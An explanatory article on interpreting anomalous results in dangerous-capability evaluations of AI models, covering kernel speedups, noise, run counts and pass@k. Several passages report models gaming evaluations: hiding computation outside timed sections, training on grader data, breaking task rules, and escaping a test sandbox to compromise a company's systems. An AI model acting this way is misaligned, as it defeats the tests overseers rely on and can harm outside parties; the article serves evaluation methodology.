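# How evaluators treat anomalous readings in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

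## What is an anomalous reading, and why can a single one matter?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, or the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development until safety work falls behind. Developers test their own models, usually before release, and outside bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test them. The results help developers decide which safeguards a model needs and who gets access to it.

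CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Evaluators can rarely measure that directly, so they give models tasks that stand in for steps on such a pathway. The scores depend on the model's ability, but also on factors such as the wording of the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and the user's expertise.

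An anomalous reading is a result far from what evaluators would expect based on repeated runs, other tests or earlier models. It may be the first sign of a new ability or an artifact of the test, and evaluators can't tell which from a table of scores.

### One model on both sides of a mark

The developer Anthropic tests its Claude models on kernel optimisation. A kernel is a small, heavily used piece of code that does an AI system's arithmetic on a chip, and the model has to make it run faster. AI research includes this kind of work, so the task is one proxy for a model's ability to automate that research. The score is the speedup, where 200× means that the new code takes one two-hundredth of the original time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model in February, equates a 4× speedup with about one hour of human work, 200× with about eight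 hours and 300× with about forty.

Opus 4.6 reached 190× in the standard version of the test, lower than the 252× its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had reached. When Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 with an experimental version of the software around the model, it reached 427×.

| Model | Software around the model | Best speedup | Position on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | standard | 252× | between 8 and 40 hours |
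| Opus 4.6 | standard | 190× | just short of 8 hours |
| Opus 4.6 | experimental | 427× | beyond 40 hours |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | standard | 399× | beyond 40 hours |

One figure put the newer model back below the eight-hour mark, and the other put it well past the forty-hour mark. Such swings happen easily because speedup is a ratio, so at the top of the range a tiny saving in running time changes it a lot. If the original code took one second, 190× would mean 5.3 milliseconds and 427× would mean 2.3, a difference of three thousandths of the original running time. The estimated hours of human effort also rise faster than the speedup. Going from 200× to 300× multiplies the speedup by 1.5 and the estimated hours by five. These hours are rough estimates, and when Anthropic reported the Opus 4.5 result, it gave marks for one hour and eight hours but not for forty.

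Analyzing a result like this requires a few terms. The task is the kernel, its instructions and its criterion for success. A run, which Anthropic's engineers call a trial, is one attempt at the task. Anthropic makes several runs because a model's outputs vary from one to the next. For Opus 4.6, it made 30 runs on each of its tests of AI research and reported the highest score on most of those tests. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and it is what differed between the 190× and 427× results. The grader decides whether a run succeeded, in this case by measuring the speedup. The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and did.

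A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The threshold at issue for Opus 4.6 is the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. No speedup on a single kernel could show that a model has this ability. Anthropic used the kernel task, with a pass mark of a 100× speedup, to rule the threshold out, reasoning that a model that fails such tasks can hardly do the whole job. Opus 4.6 exceeded 100× on average, so the task could no longer rule the threshold out on either of the two readings.

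The 427× reading changed the estimate of how close the model was to the threshold. Anthropic took the gap between the two harnesses as a sign of "capability overhang", meaning ability that the model already has and that better tooling would release. It described its case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had already promised such a report for any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so the kernel reading was not the only reason. Anthropic based its conclusion that the model stayed below the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

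By June 2026 the kernel task had lost even that supporting role, and Anthropic kept its automated research tasks only for comparison with earlier models. By then, its policy set the threshold at replacing all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or at a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress through automation.

### Four explanations

A reading can stand out by chance, because the test setup was faulty, because the model succeeded in a way the rules forbid, or because the model really has the ability.

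Chance affects results through both measurement and the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners, includes a small example of measurement noise from everyday work. After optimising some code, the model ran about 160 further experiments on identical code in search of a lucky timing. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, and the model logged a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, a gain of 1.4 per cent from luck alone. Noise on that scale could not turn 190× into 427×. The model's behaviour is probably a larger source of chance, since one run may find a clever rearrangement of the code that the next run misses. If few runs find the best rearrangement, a batch of 30 may contain none, which may fully explain the fall from 252× to 190×.

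An artefact is a reading caused by a fault in the test setup rather than by the model's ability. Some faults lower scores. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had restricted models to 200,000 tokens of working text (a token is a fragment of a word) even when they could handle a million. It reran Opus 4.6, and the kernel score in the updated table is still 190×, so this bug does not explain the low reading. A grader can also reject good work. Anthropic describes a model that "failed" a test as written although it had found a better solution for the user. Other faults raise scores, as when a grader accepts bad work.

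Outsiders often can't tell whether a fault in a test raised or lowered a model's score. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 became the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in a computational-biology set. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the set, citing concerns about the task specifications and scoring, but didn't say whether these had raised or lowered the models' scores.

Faults of this kind can also create a false difference between two models. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of advice from an Anthropic engineer, describes a newer model that seemed much better than an older one at a database task. The newer model habitually capped the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once the engineer repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Presumably the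 older model's score had been the misleading one, although the newer model's score looked like the anomaly.

Unequal conditions raise the same doubt in trials with people. In an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not, biologists wrote a protocol for making a difficult virus. Those with Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for an earlier group with Opus 4.5. Anthropic pointed out that the later group had three days and the earlier group had four. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic adds that everyone had the same 16 hours of working time, which makes the extra day a weaker explanation for the difference in errors.

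Evaluators say a model cheated when it succeeds by a forbidden route, without claiming anything about what it intended. Mythos Preview provided two clear examples. In a task where it had to speed up the training of a small language model, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the measured time covered little more than a lookup. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the affected runs and had people check every top-scoring run.

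Earlier versions of the kernel task restricted which optimisations the model could use, while the harness kept prompting it to look for further improvements. Under that pressure, models often broke the restrictions, and the grader did not reject the results. Anthropic concluded that the scores measured "a combination of true performance and willingness to violate instructions" and stopped relying on those versions. The version that produced the 190× and 427× results has no such restrictions, so a model cannot inflate its score by breaking them, though this does not rule out every other way of inflating it.

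Unlike the other explanations, cheating can only inflate a score. But a model that cheated may still have been able to do the task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, Anthropic identified 11 answers that Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended means. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model answered 8 of the 11 correctly.

The reading may also be right. A model may be better than expected, or worse, since newer models do not improve at everything. Models also need the right conditions to show what they can do, and evaluators call providing those conditions elicitation. If the experimental harness elicited more of what Opus 4.6 could do, then 427× is the sound reading and 190× understates the model's ability.

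Anthropic chose this last explanation, and later evidence makes it more plausible. Mythos Preview reached 399× in the standard harness, on a run that had passed human review, so a legitimate speedup above 300× is possible on this task. This does not prove that the 427× run was clean, and more than one explanation may apply. For example, a better harness may have raised scores overall, and the 427× run may also have been lucky. The published histogram of kernel scores leaves out the experimental harness, so readers cannot tell whether 427× was a typical result there or a lucky one.

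### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task. A single failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have been unlucky, run short of time or lacked a tool. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a certain ability, and that a model with the ability would succeed in one run out of ten. A single failure lowers the evaluator's estimate only to 47 per cent, because a model with the ability would still fail nine times in ten. A single success raises it to 100 per cent, because a model without the ability would never succeed.

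That holds only if the test never records a false success. If it wrongly records a success in 1 per cent of the runs that should fail, one success raises the belief to 92 per cent. If it does so in 5 per cent, one success raises the belief to 74 per cent. A single failure leaves the belief at 47 per cent in every case. The weight of a success therefore depends on how thoroughly evaluators have ruled out artefacts and cheating, and it falls quickly when they have not.

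This asymmetry is a problem for tests meant to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, because they rely on failures and a single failure is weak evidence. A genuine success shows only that the model can do that task, not that it has reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 passed the mark for forty hours of expert work on a kernel, but Anthropic's staff reported that it had trouble managing a week of ordinary, ambiguous work.

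Sometimes a model cheats on a test by using a dangerous capability. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, models in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke out of their isolated environment, compromised Hugging Face's systems and took information that helped them cheat. This made their score meaningless, but the episode gives about as strong evidence as one event can of what the models can do to a real company's systems.

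Still, evaluators cannot accept every success as real just to be safe. A false success can trigger expensive safeguards or hold back a harmless model. It also hides the model's true capability, as in the restricted kernel tasks, where nobody could say afterwards how much of the score was skill.

Wanting to avoid a false alarm can also lead evaluators to scrutinize alarming results more than reassuring ones. In the staff survey on Opus 4.6, 5 of the 16 people first answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to within three months, given better tooling. Anthropic went back to those five because some of their other answers did not fit with this one. It found that each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it published a result of 0 of 16. Anthropic describes no such follow-up with the eleven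 who had answered no, and rechecking only the yes answers could only lower the count. For Mythos Preview, 5 of the 18 people surveyed gave a comparable answer, and Anthropic did not follow up with them. The raw answers about the two models were therefore almost the same, but the published figures were 0 of 16 and 5 of 18.

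## How far can a score move by chance, and how many runs settle it?

Of the four explanations for an anomalous reading, chance is the easiest to test, because evaluators can run the model again and see whether the result recurs. The number of runs they need depends on how much the score varies between runs with the same setup. Scores for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, vary more than a single figure in a results table suggests.

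### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a less probable token. Two runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software should always take the most probable token, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how the server batches requests. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen.

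One different token can change a whole run, because each new token depends on everything written before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes an example from a coding task in Django, a web framework. Two runs of the same model at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code in general. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. Setting the temperature to 0 delays the split but does not prevent it. For one model in the paper's tests, the median pair of runs split at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

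Tools also add variation, because a web service may respond slowly or refuse a request when too many have arrived. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave each query 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure.

On long tasks these small differences can produce very different results. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on office work that spans several business applications and scored each run by the weighted share of checkpoints it passed. On an expense claim, the model Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs, while another model scored 0.10 all three times. The researchers restored the applications to the same starting state before every run, so leftovers from earlier runs can't explain the swings, though a slow page could. They attribute the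 swings to early choices, such as which application to open first, that leave too few steps to recover from a bad start. They picked these cases for being striking, so the scores show how far a score can move, not how far it usually does.

### How much a whole score moves

Averages over many tasks vary less. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two harnesses and two temperatures, then tested each of the twelve combinations in ten full runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. This produced 60,000 transcripts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run's score lies from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It was never lower at temperature 0 than at the other temperature.

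A power calculation turns such a figure into a number of rounds. Evaluators choose the smallest difference they care about, the false-alarm rate they will accept (usually 5 per cent) and the chance they want of detecting a real difference (usually 80 per cent). With those usual values, each model needs roughly 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)² rounds. For a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a difference of 2 points, that is 16 × 2.25 ÷ 4, or 9. For a difference of 1 point it is 36, because halving the difference quadruples the work. Bjarnason and colleagues give these requirements:

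| Difference to detect | Rounds if the standard deviation is 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each round in the table contains 500 tasks, but tests of dangerous capabilities often have far fewer. If results on each task varied as much from run to run in a set of 20, the standard deviation of a round would be five times as large, 7.5 points instead of 1.5, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. The smallest difference nine rounds could detect would then be 10 points, instead of the 2 in the bottom row.

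A test with a single task has no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and scored each result on a million flights the agents had never seen. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Among runs that kept to the task's rules, the median pairing's standard deviation was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095. When they compared two pairings on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44 per cent of possible draws. Telling two agents apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. That estimate is optimistic because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the data.

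In their data, the best of 302 rule-abiding runs scored 0.7695, and all seven runs that scored higher, up to 0.8293, had broken a rule. A reading well outside the spread of many repeated runs probably has some cause other than luck, but evaluators can only say this if they have measured the spread.

### The noise that repetition removes and the noise it leaves

An average score is uncertain for two reasons. The model may do better or worse on another attempt at the same task, and a different selection of tasks might have been easier or harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the names prediction noise and data noise for these. If evaluators draw *n* tasks from a larger population and run each one *T* times, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is

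σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (n × T)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of one task. The standard errors of the two parts are σ_b / √n and σ_w / √(nT). More runs increase *T*, which appears only in the second part.

Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of runs overall. A single pass-or-fail result then has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose also that 60 per cent of this variance lies between tasks. The standard errors, in percentage points, come out as follows:

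| Design | Total runs | From the selection of tasks | From run-to-run variation | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 200 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| 20 tasks, 100 runs each | 2,000 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| 100 tasks, 2 runs each | 200 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Going from 10 runs per task to 100 adds 1,800 runs and barely changes the combined error. For a fixed budget it is better to add tasks, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend doing so until the tasks run out. A small set of specialised tasks runs out almost at once.

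The column to use depends on the question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's particular tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a surprising score on 20 tasks would recur on the same tasks needs only the run-to-run column, and ten runs of each task answer that fairly well. Finding out whether the model has the skill the tasks represent requires the combined column. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication in February, some pairs of models may differ significantly on a benchmark but not in generalized accuracy.

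A common shortcut is to treat all 200 runs as independent and compute √(0.21 / 200), which gives 3.2 points. This is too wide for the first question, where the answer is 2.0 points, and much too narrow for the second, where it is 8.2.

The intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between tasks, is 0.6 in this example. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark. Repeating every task endlessly would shrink the combined standard error of a one-run-per-task test by 23 per cent at 0.59, but by less than 3 per cent at 0.95.

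Mustahsan and colleagues measured the same quantity on questions that require web search and reasoning, with up to 64 runs per question. On the hardest level of the GAIA benchmark, GPT-4o was correct on 6.6 per cent of attempts, with an intraclass correlation of 0.304, so about 70 per cent of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 was correct on 44.2 per cent, with a correlation of 0.629. The GPT-4o result is more relevant to dangerous capabilities, because a new ability is likely to appear first as a few scattered successes on hard tasks, where a single run is least informative. The correlation took 8 to 16 runs per question to stabilise on structured tasks and 32 or more on complex reasoning.

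They then argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation also rises, at least when choosing components for an agent. That rule seems too strict for spotting danger. If a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest is followed by one that solves each task 80 per cent of the time, the correlation falls from 1 to 0, even though the second model is more capable.

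### Ten runs of one hard task

Dangerous-capability evaluators often have a handful of tasks, each slow and expensive to run, and care about each one separately. If they run one task ten times, an exact 95 per cent interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with the number of successes. It excludes any rate so low that there would be less than a 2.5 per cent chance of getting at least that many successes, and any rate so high that there would be less than a 2.5 per cent chance of getting that many or fewer.

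| Successes in 10 runs | Exact 95% interval | Ruled out | Still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% to 31% | success in a third of runs or more | success in one run out of five |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | success in half of runs or more | success in one run out of a hundred |
| 3 | 7% to 65% | a rate of 5% or below, or above two-thirds | success in one run out of ten, or in most runs |

Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds one time in five fails ten times in a row 11 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds one time in ten does so 35 per cent of the time. If no run succeeds, evaluators need 36 runs to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 10 per cent and 368 to bring it below 1 per cent. In Anthropic's kernel test, if one run in thirty finds the best rearrangement of the code, a batch of 30 runs has a 36 per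 cent chance of missing it.

The textbook interval, which is the average plus or minus about two standard errors, doesn't work for these numbers. With 0 successes in ten runs it has no width, which would imply that ten failures prove the task impossible. With 1 success it runs from minus 9 to 29 per cent.

Even the exact interval is valid only if the runs are independent and the grader is right. If a broken tool makes all ten runs fail, a hundred more would fail too. Repeating the test doesn't remove a fault in the setup, so a stable reading can still be an artefact.

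### Many tests produce outliers by themselves

Evaluators usually run more than one test. Suppose they run 100 independent tests and flag any result that would occur by chance only once in 100 times. If the model hasn't changed, each test has a 99 per cent chance of not being flagged, so the chance that none are flagged is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. That leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag.

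Suppose evaluators run a new model ten times on each of 100 tasks on which earlier models succeeded in 5 per cent of runs. If the new model's true success rate is also 5 per cent, it has about a 1 in 87 chance of succeeding three or more times on a given task. The evaluators should therefore expect roughly one task to show a success rate of 30 per cent or higher by chance, which would look like at least a sixfold jump if they saw that task alone.

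Tests of a real model are not independent, because their results all depend on the model's strengths and weaknesses, and often on the same harness. False flags therefore tend to occur in clusters or not at all, but their expected number is the same as if the tests were independent.

The standard remedy is a stricter threshold. A Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so keeping the chance of any false flag among 100 tests to 5 per cent means allowing each test a chance of only 1 in 2,000. In this example, a task would then need five successes in ten runs to be flagged, instead of three. But if the model's true success rate on one task has risen from 5 to 30 per cent, it gets three or more successes 62 per cent of the time and five or more only 15 per cent of the time. When a missed ability could be dangerous, it makes more sense to keep the lower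 threshold and rerun each flagged task.

### Why confirmation needs fresh runs

An extreme score is usually partly due to chance, which does not carry over to the next run. The score therefore tends to move back towards the average when someone repeats the test, even if nothing else changes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a case from her own evaluation tool. One configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, and a single task, with a gap of 0.300, accounted for the lead. She ran every task three more times with each configuration, and the overall lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task with the 0.300 gap, both configurations scored 0.800 every time, so the original lead had come entirely from one unusually low score for the trailing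 configuration.

Only fresh runs give an unbiased estimate of the success rate, because evaluators singled out the original runs for their extreme result. In the example with 100 tasks, one task showed three successes in ten runs by luck. Its true rate is still 5 per cent, so ten fresh runs will show at most one success 91 per cent of the time. If the fresh runs show none and the evaluators add them to the old ones, they get 3 out of 20, or 15 per cent, which is three times the true rate.

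The same selection exaggerates real effects. If a task's true success rate has risen to 15 per cent, it will sometimes reach the threshold of three successes and be correctly flagged, but the observed rate will then be at least 30 per cent, double the true rate or more. Jarmak makes the general point that in small experiments, estimates that pass a significance test tend to be inflated.

Confirming a flag takes much less work than the first sweep, because evaluators need to rerun only the flagged tasks. In this example, thirty fresh runs with a threshold of five successes separate the two cases well. A model still at 5 per cent reaches the threshold 1.6 per cent of the time, and one at 30 per cent reaches it 97 per cent of the time. Evaluators should fix the number of runs and the threshold beforehand, since anyone who keeps adding runs until the answer looks right is more likely to get that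 answer by chance. They should also rerun surprisingly low results, since rechecking only the high ones biases the results downwards, as in Anthropic's staff survey.

### Pulling in an extreme estimate

When evaluators can't do more runs, a hierarchical model can partly substitute for them. Evaluators use it to estimate, from results on related tasks, how much of an extreme reading to believe. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's version, a method and software package designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

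A hierarchical model uses partial pooling to estimate the success rates of related tasks together. It assumes that the true rates cluster around a common average, estimates how widely they spread, and moves each task's estimate towards that average. Estimates based on few runs move the most. This makes the estimate for a task with five runs less subject to chance than one based on those runs alone, while still allowing for real differences between tasks that a single combined rate would hide.

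A simple version of the calculation appears in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024):

estimate = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (observed − μ)

Here μ is the average across tasks, τ the standard deviation of the true rates and σ the standard error of the observed one. Suppose related tasks average 20 per cent with a τ of 10 points, and one task shows 3 successes in 5 runs, or 60 per cent. With five runs at a rate of about 20 per cent, σ² is 0.2 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.032, while τ² is 0.01. The fraction comes to 0.24, and the estimate drops from 60 to 30 per cent. Had the task shown 30 successes in 50 runs, the fraction would be 0.76 and the estimate 50 per cent. The observed rate is the same in both cases, but the second has earned more trust. (HiBayES models the pass-or-fail counts directly, so its figures would differ somewhat.)

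The method also helps evaluators judge whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold at 25 per cent correct answers and ask whether 24.9 per cent is harmless and 25.1 per cent risky. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the probability that the true rate exceeds the threshold. In their example, that probability is about 70 per cent with five runs, and with 50 runs it is nearly certain that the rate exceeds the threshold. They add that a joint model of all tests needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything at once. This is true to the extent that the model's assumptions hold.

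Keller and colleagues recommend a closely related family, generalized linear mixed models, which they tried on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. The mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, and they split the variance into its two parts. Language models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of puzzles, but they tended to get the same question right or wrong every time on word problems about small tables and were less consistent on logical fallacies. The mixed models also estimate how hard each question is, which can expose faulty questions. They require more assumptions than a simple average, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

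Partial pooling relies on the assumption that the task with the unusual result is similar to the others, which is a particular concern in tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model has learned one specific skill, such as exploiting a particular kind of software flaw, its success on that task may be real, but partial pooling will still pull its estimated success rate toward the average. Three genuine successes in five runs prove that the model can do the task, whatever the pooled estimate is. Evaluators who use the method on an alarming result should publish the raw count beside the pooled figure and run that task as many more times as they can.

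## Should the best run, the average or the agreement of several count?

Evaluators who run a task ten times usually have to reduce the ten results to a single figure to compare with a threshold. The method they choose can determine whether an anomalous run changes the conclusion.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a kernel and reaches speedups of 150, 155, 160, 165, 170, 180, 190, 195, 200 and 435. The mean is the total divided by ten. The median is the middle of the ordered list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth results. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of results at each end before averaging, here the highest and the lowest. The maximum is the best result. The table also shows what each figure would be if the best run had reached an ordinary 185× instead.

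| Measure | With the 435× run | With 185× in its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 200× | 175× |
| Median | 175× | 175× |
| Trimmed mean | 177× | 175× |
| Maximum | 435× | 200× |

The 435× spike raises the mean by 25, enough to reach Anthropic's threshold for eight hours of human work. It also sets the maximum, but it hardly changes the trimmed mean and doesn't change the median. The median is the best of these four figures if the spike came from a timing fault, but the worst if the model really found a better design, because anyone who has that code can keep it and ignore the other nine versions.

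With pass-or-fail results, the mean is the success rate and the median is the majority outcome. A model that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 has the same median as one that never succeeds. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest results turns 1 success in 10 into 0 in 8. The median and the trimmed mean are therefore poor choices when a few successes would matter.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

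pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. To estimate it, evaluators make a larger number of runs *n*, count the successes *c*, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs that all failed. With 3 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 per cent. For a single attempt, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30 per cent.

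A simpler method puts the observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 83 per cent for five attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the formula above, shows that this method underestimates pass@k on average. The simpler method in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can count the same failure twice. If a model's true single-run rate is 30 per cent, its true pass@5 is 83 per cent. Over many batches of ten runs, the formula averages that figure, while the simpler method averages 76 per cent.

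The formula is right on average, but the estimate from any one batch can be far off. The same model will sometimes succeed once in ten runs, which gives an estimated pass@5 of 50 per cent, and sometimes three times, which gives 92 per cent. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with true success rates from about 7 to 65 per cent, and therefore with a pass@5 anywhere from 29 to over 99 per cent.

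The opposite measure is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, which evaluators can estimate as C(c, k) / C(n, k). As Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note, the benchmark τ-bench uses this probability, under the name pass^k, to measure how consistent an agent is.

| Successes in 10 runs | One run succeeds | At least one of two | At least one of five | Both of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
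| 2 | 20% | 38% | 78% | 2% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% | 92% | 7% |
| 6 | 60% | 87% | 100% | 33% |

A single success has a large effect on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, but no effect on the estimated chance that two runs both succeed. Grading errors also have a large effect on pass@k. If the grader wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failed runs, a model that can never do the task will have a pass@5 of 5 per cent and a pass@100 of 63 per cent.

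For a set of tasks, evaluators should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. *CodeGen* (2022), which describes a code-writing model, does this with 200 samples per problem. Applying the pass@k formula to the overall success rate assumes that every task is equally hard, which can badly overstate what retries achieve. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.4 had a single-run success rate of 52.4 per cent and a pass@5 of 71.4 per cent on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level cyber tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard, five attempts would have raised the rate to about 98 per cent. The percentages and error margins fit a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.4 would have solved 15 at least once and never solved six.

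GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model the institute had tested (90.5 per cent) but the second-highest single-run rate (66.7 per cent), so which model ranked as most capable depended on the measure, though OpenAI adds that the lead was within the margin of error.

### Who gets to try again?

Someone attacking a computer network with a model's help can often start over after a failure, and will know when an attempt has worked because they can see the protected data. The relevant figure for this attacker is pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts they can make. An attacker who gets only one attempt, or who can make many but can't recognise success, faces the single-run rate. If 30 per cent of a model's protocols for making a virus would work and a user can't tell which, picking one of five at random still gives a 30 per cent chance of success.

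Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how much retrying helps in a harmless task, predicting late flights. They first rejected programs that broke the rules, since those had scored highest. They then chose the best program from three attempts, using data that the agents could see, and scored it on flights that the agents had never seen. The median gain over a single attempt was 0.0081 on their accuracy scale, about three-quarters of a typical standard deviation between runs, so selection works even when the test for success is imperfect.

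The argument assumes that an attacker can fail without consequence, but defenders may notice a failed attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has probability *d* of getting the attacker shut out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are shut out then succeeds with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Single-run success rate | No failures noticed | 10% noticed | 50% noticed | Every failure noticed |
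| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 10% | 5% |

The single-run success rate applies to an attacker who gets only one attempt. Most real attackers can retry, but not without limit. Good monitoring reduces the number of attempts an attacker gets, so it helps most against a model that rarely succeeds.

Users may also recognise good results only imperfectly. Suppose a user's check accepts 90 per cent of good results and 20 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of the model's results are good, 66 per cent of those the check accepts will be good, but that share falls to 19 per cent if only 5 per cent of the model's results are good. In Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos Preview, several experts found the model most helpful where they knew least, and one of them warned that people may struggle to see errors outside their own field. A novice would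 have even more trouble, so pass@k probably overstates the danger for tasks whose results only a laboratory can check.

In other cases pass@k understates an attacker's chance of success. Evaluators normally start each run afresh, but a real attacker can keep the passwords and network maps from a failed attempt and begin the next one further along. An attacker may also have far more attempts than the evaluators made. If ten runs all fail, the formula gives zero for every *k* up to ten and no estimate beyond that. A model with a 5 per cent success rate fails ten times in a row 60 per cent of the time, yet someone using it for 100 independent attempts would have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

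An attacker may also make one attempt on each of many targets. A 30 per cent single-run success rate then means about 30 breaches per 100 equally vulnerable companies, so the mean gives the expected damage. The probability that all *k* runs succeed matters when an actor must succeed every time, as a model would if it had to escape detection on ten separate occasions. With a 90 per cent chance on each occasion, its chance of escaping detection on all ten would be about 35 per cent.

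### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

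If three runs completed all 32 steps and the average was 22, the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. That is only about two steps more than the Opus 4.6 average, so most of the six-step gap between the models comes from the three completed attacks. A median would probably have shown a smaller gap than the mean.

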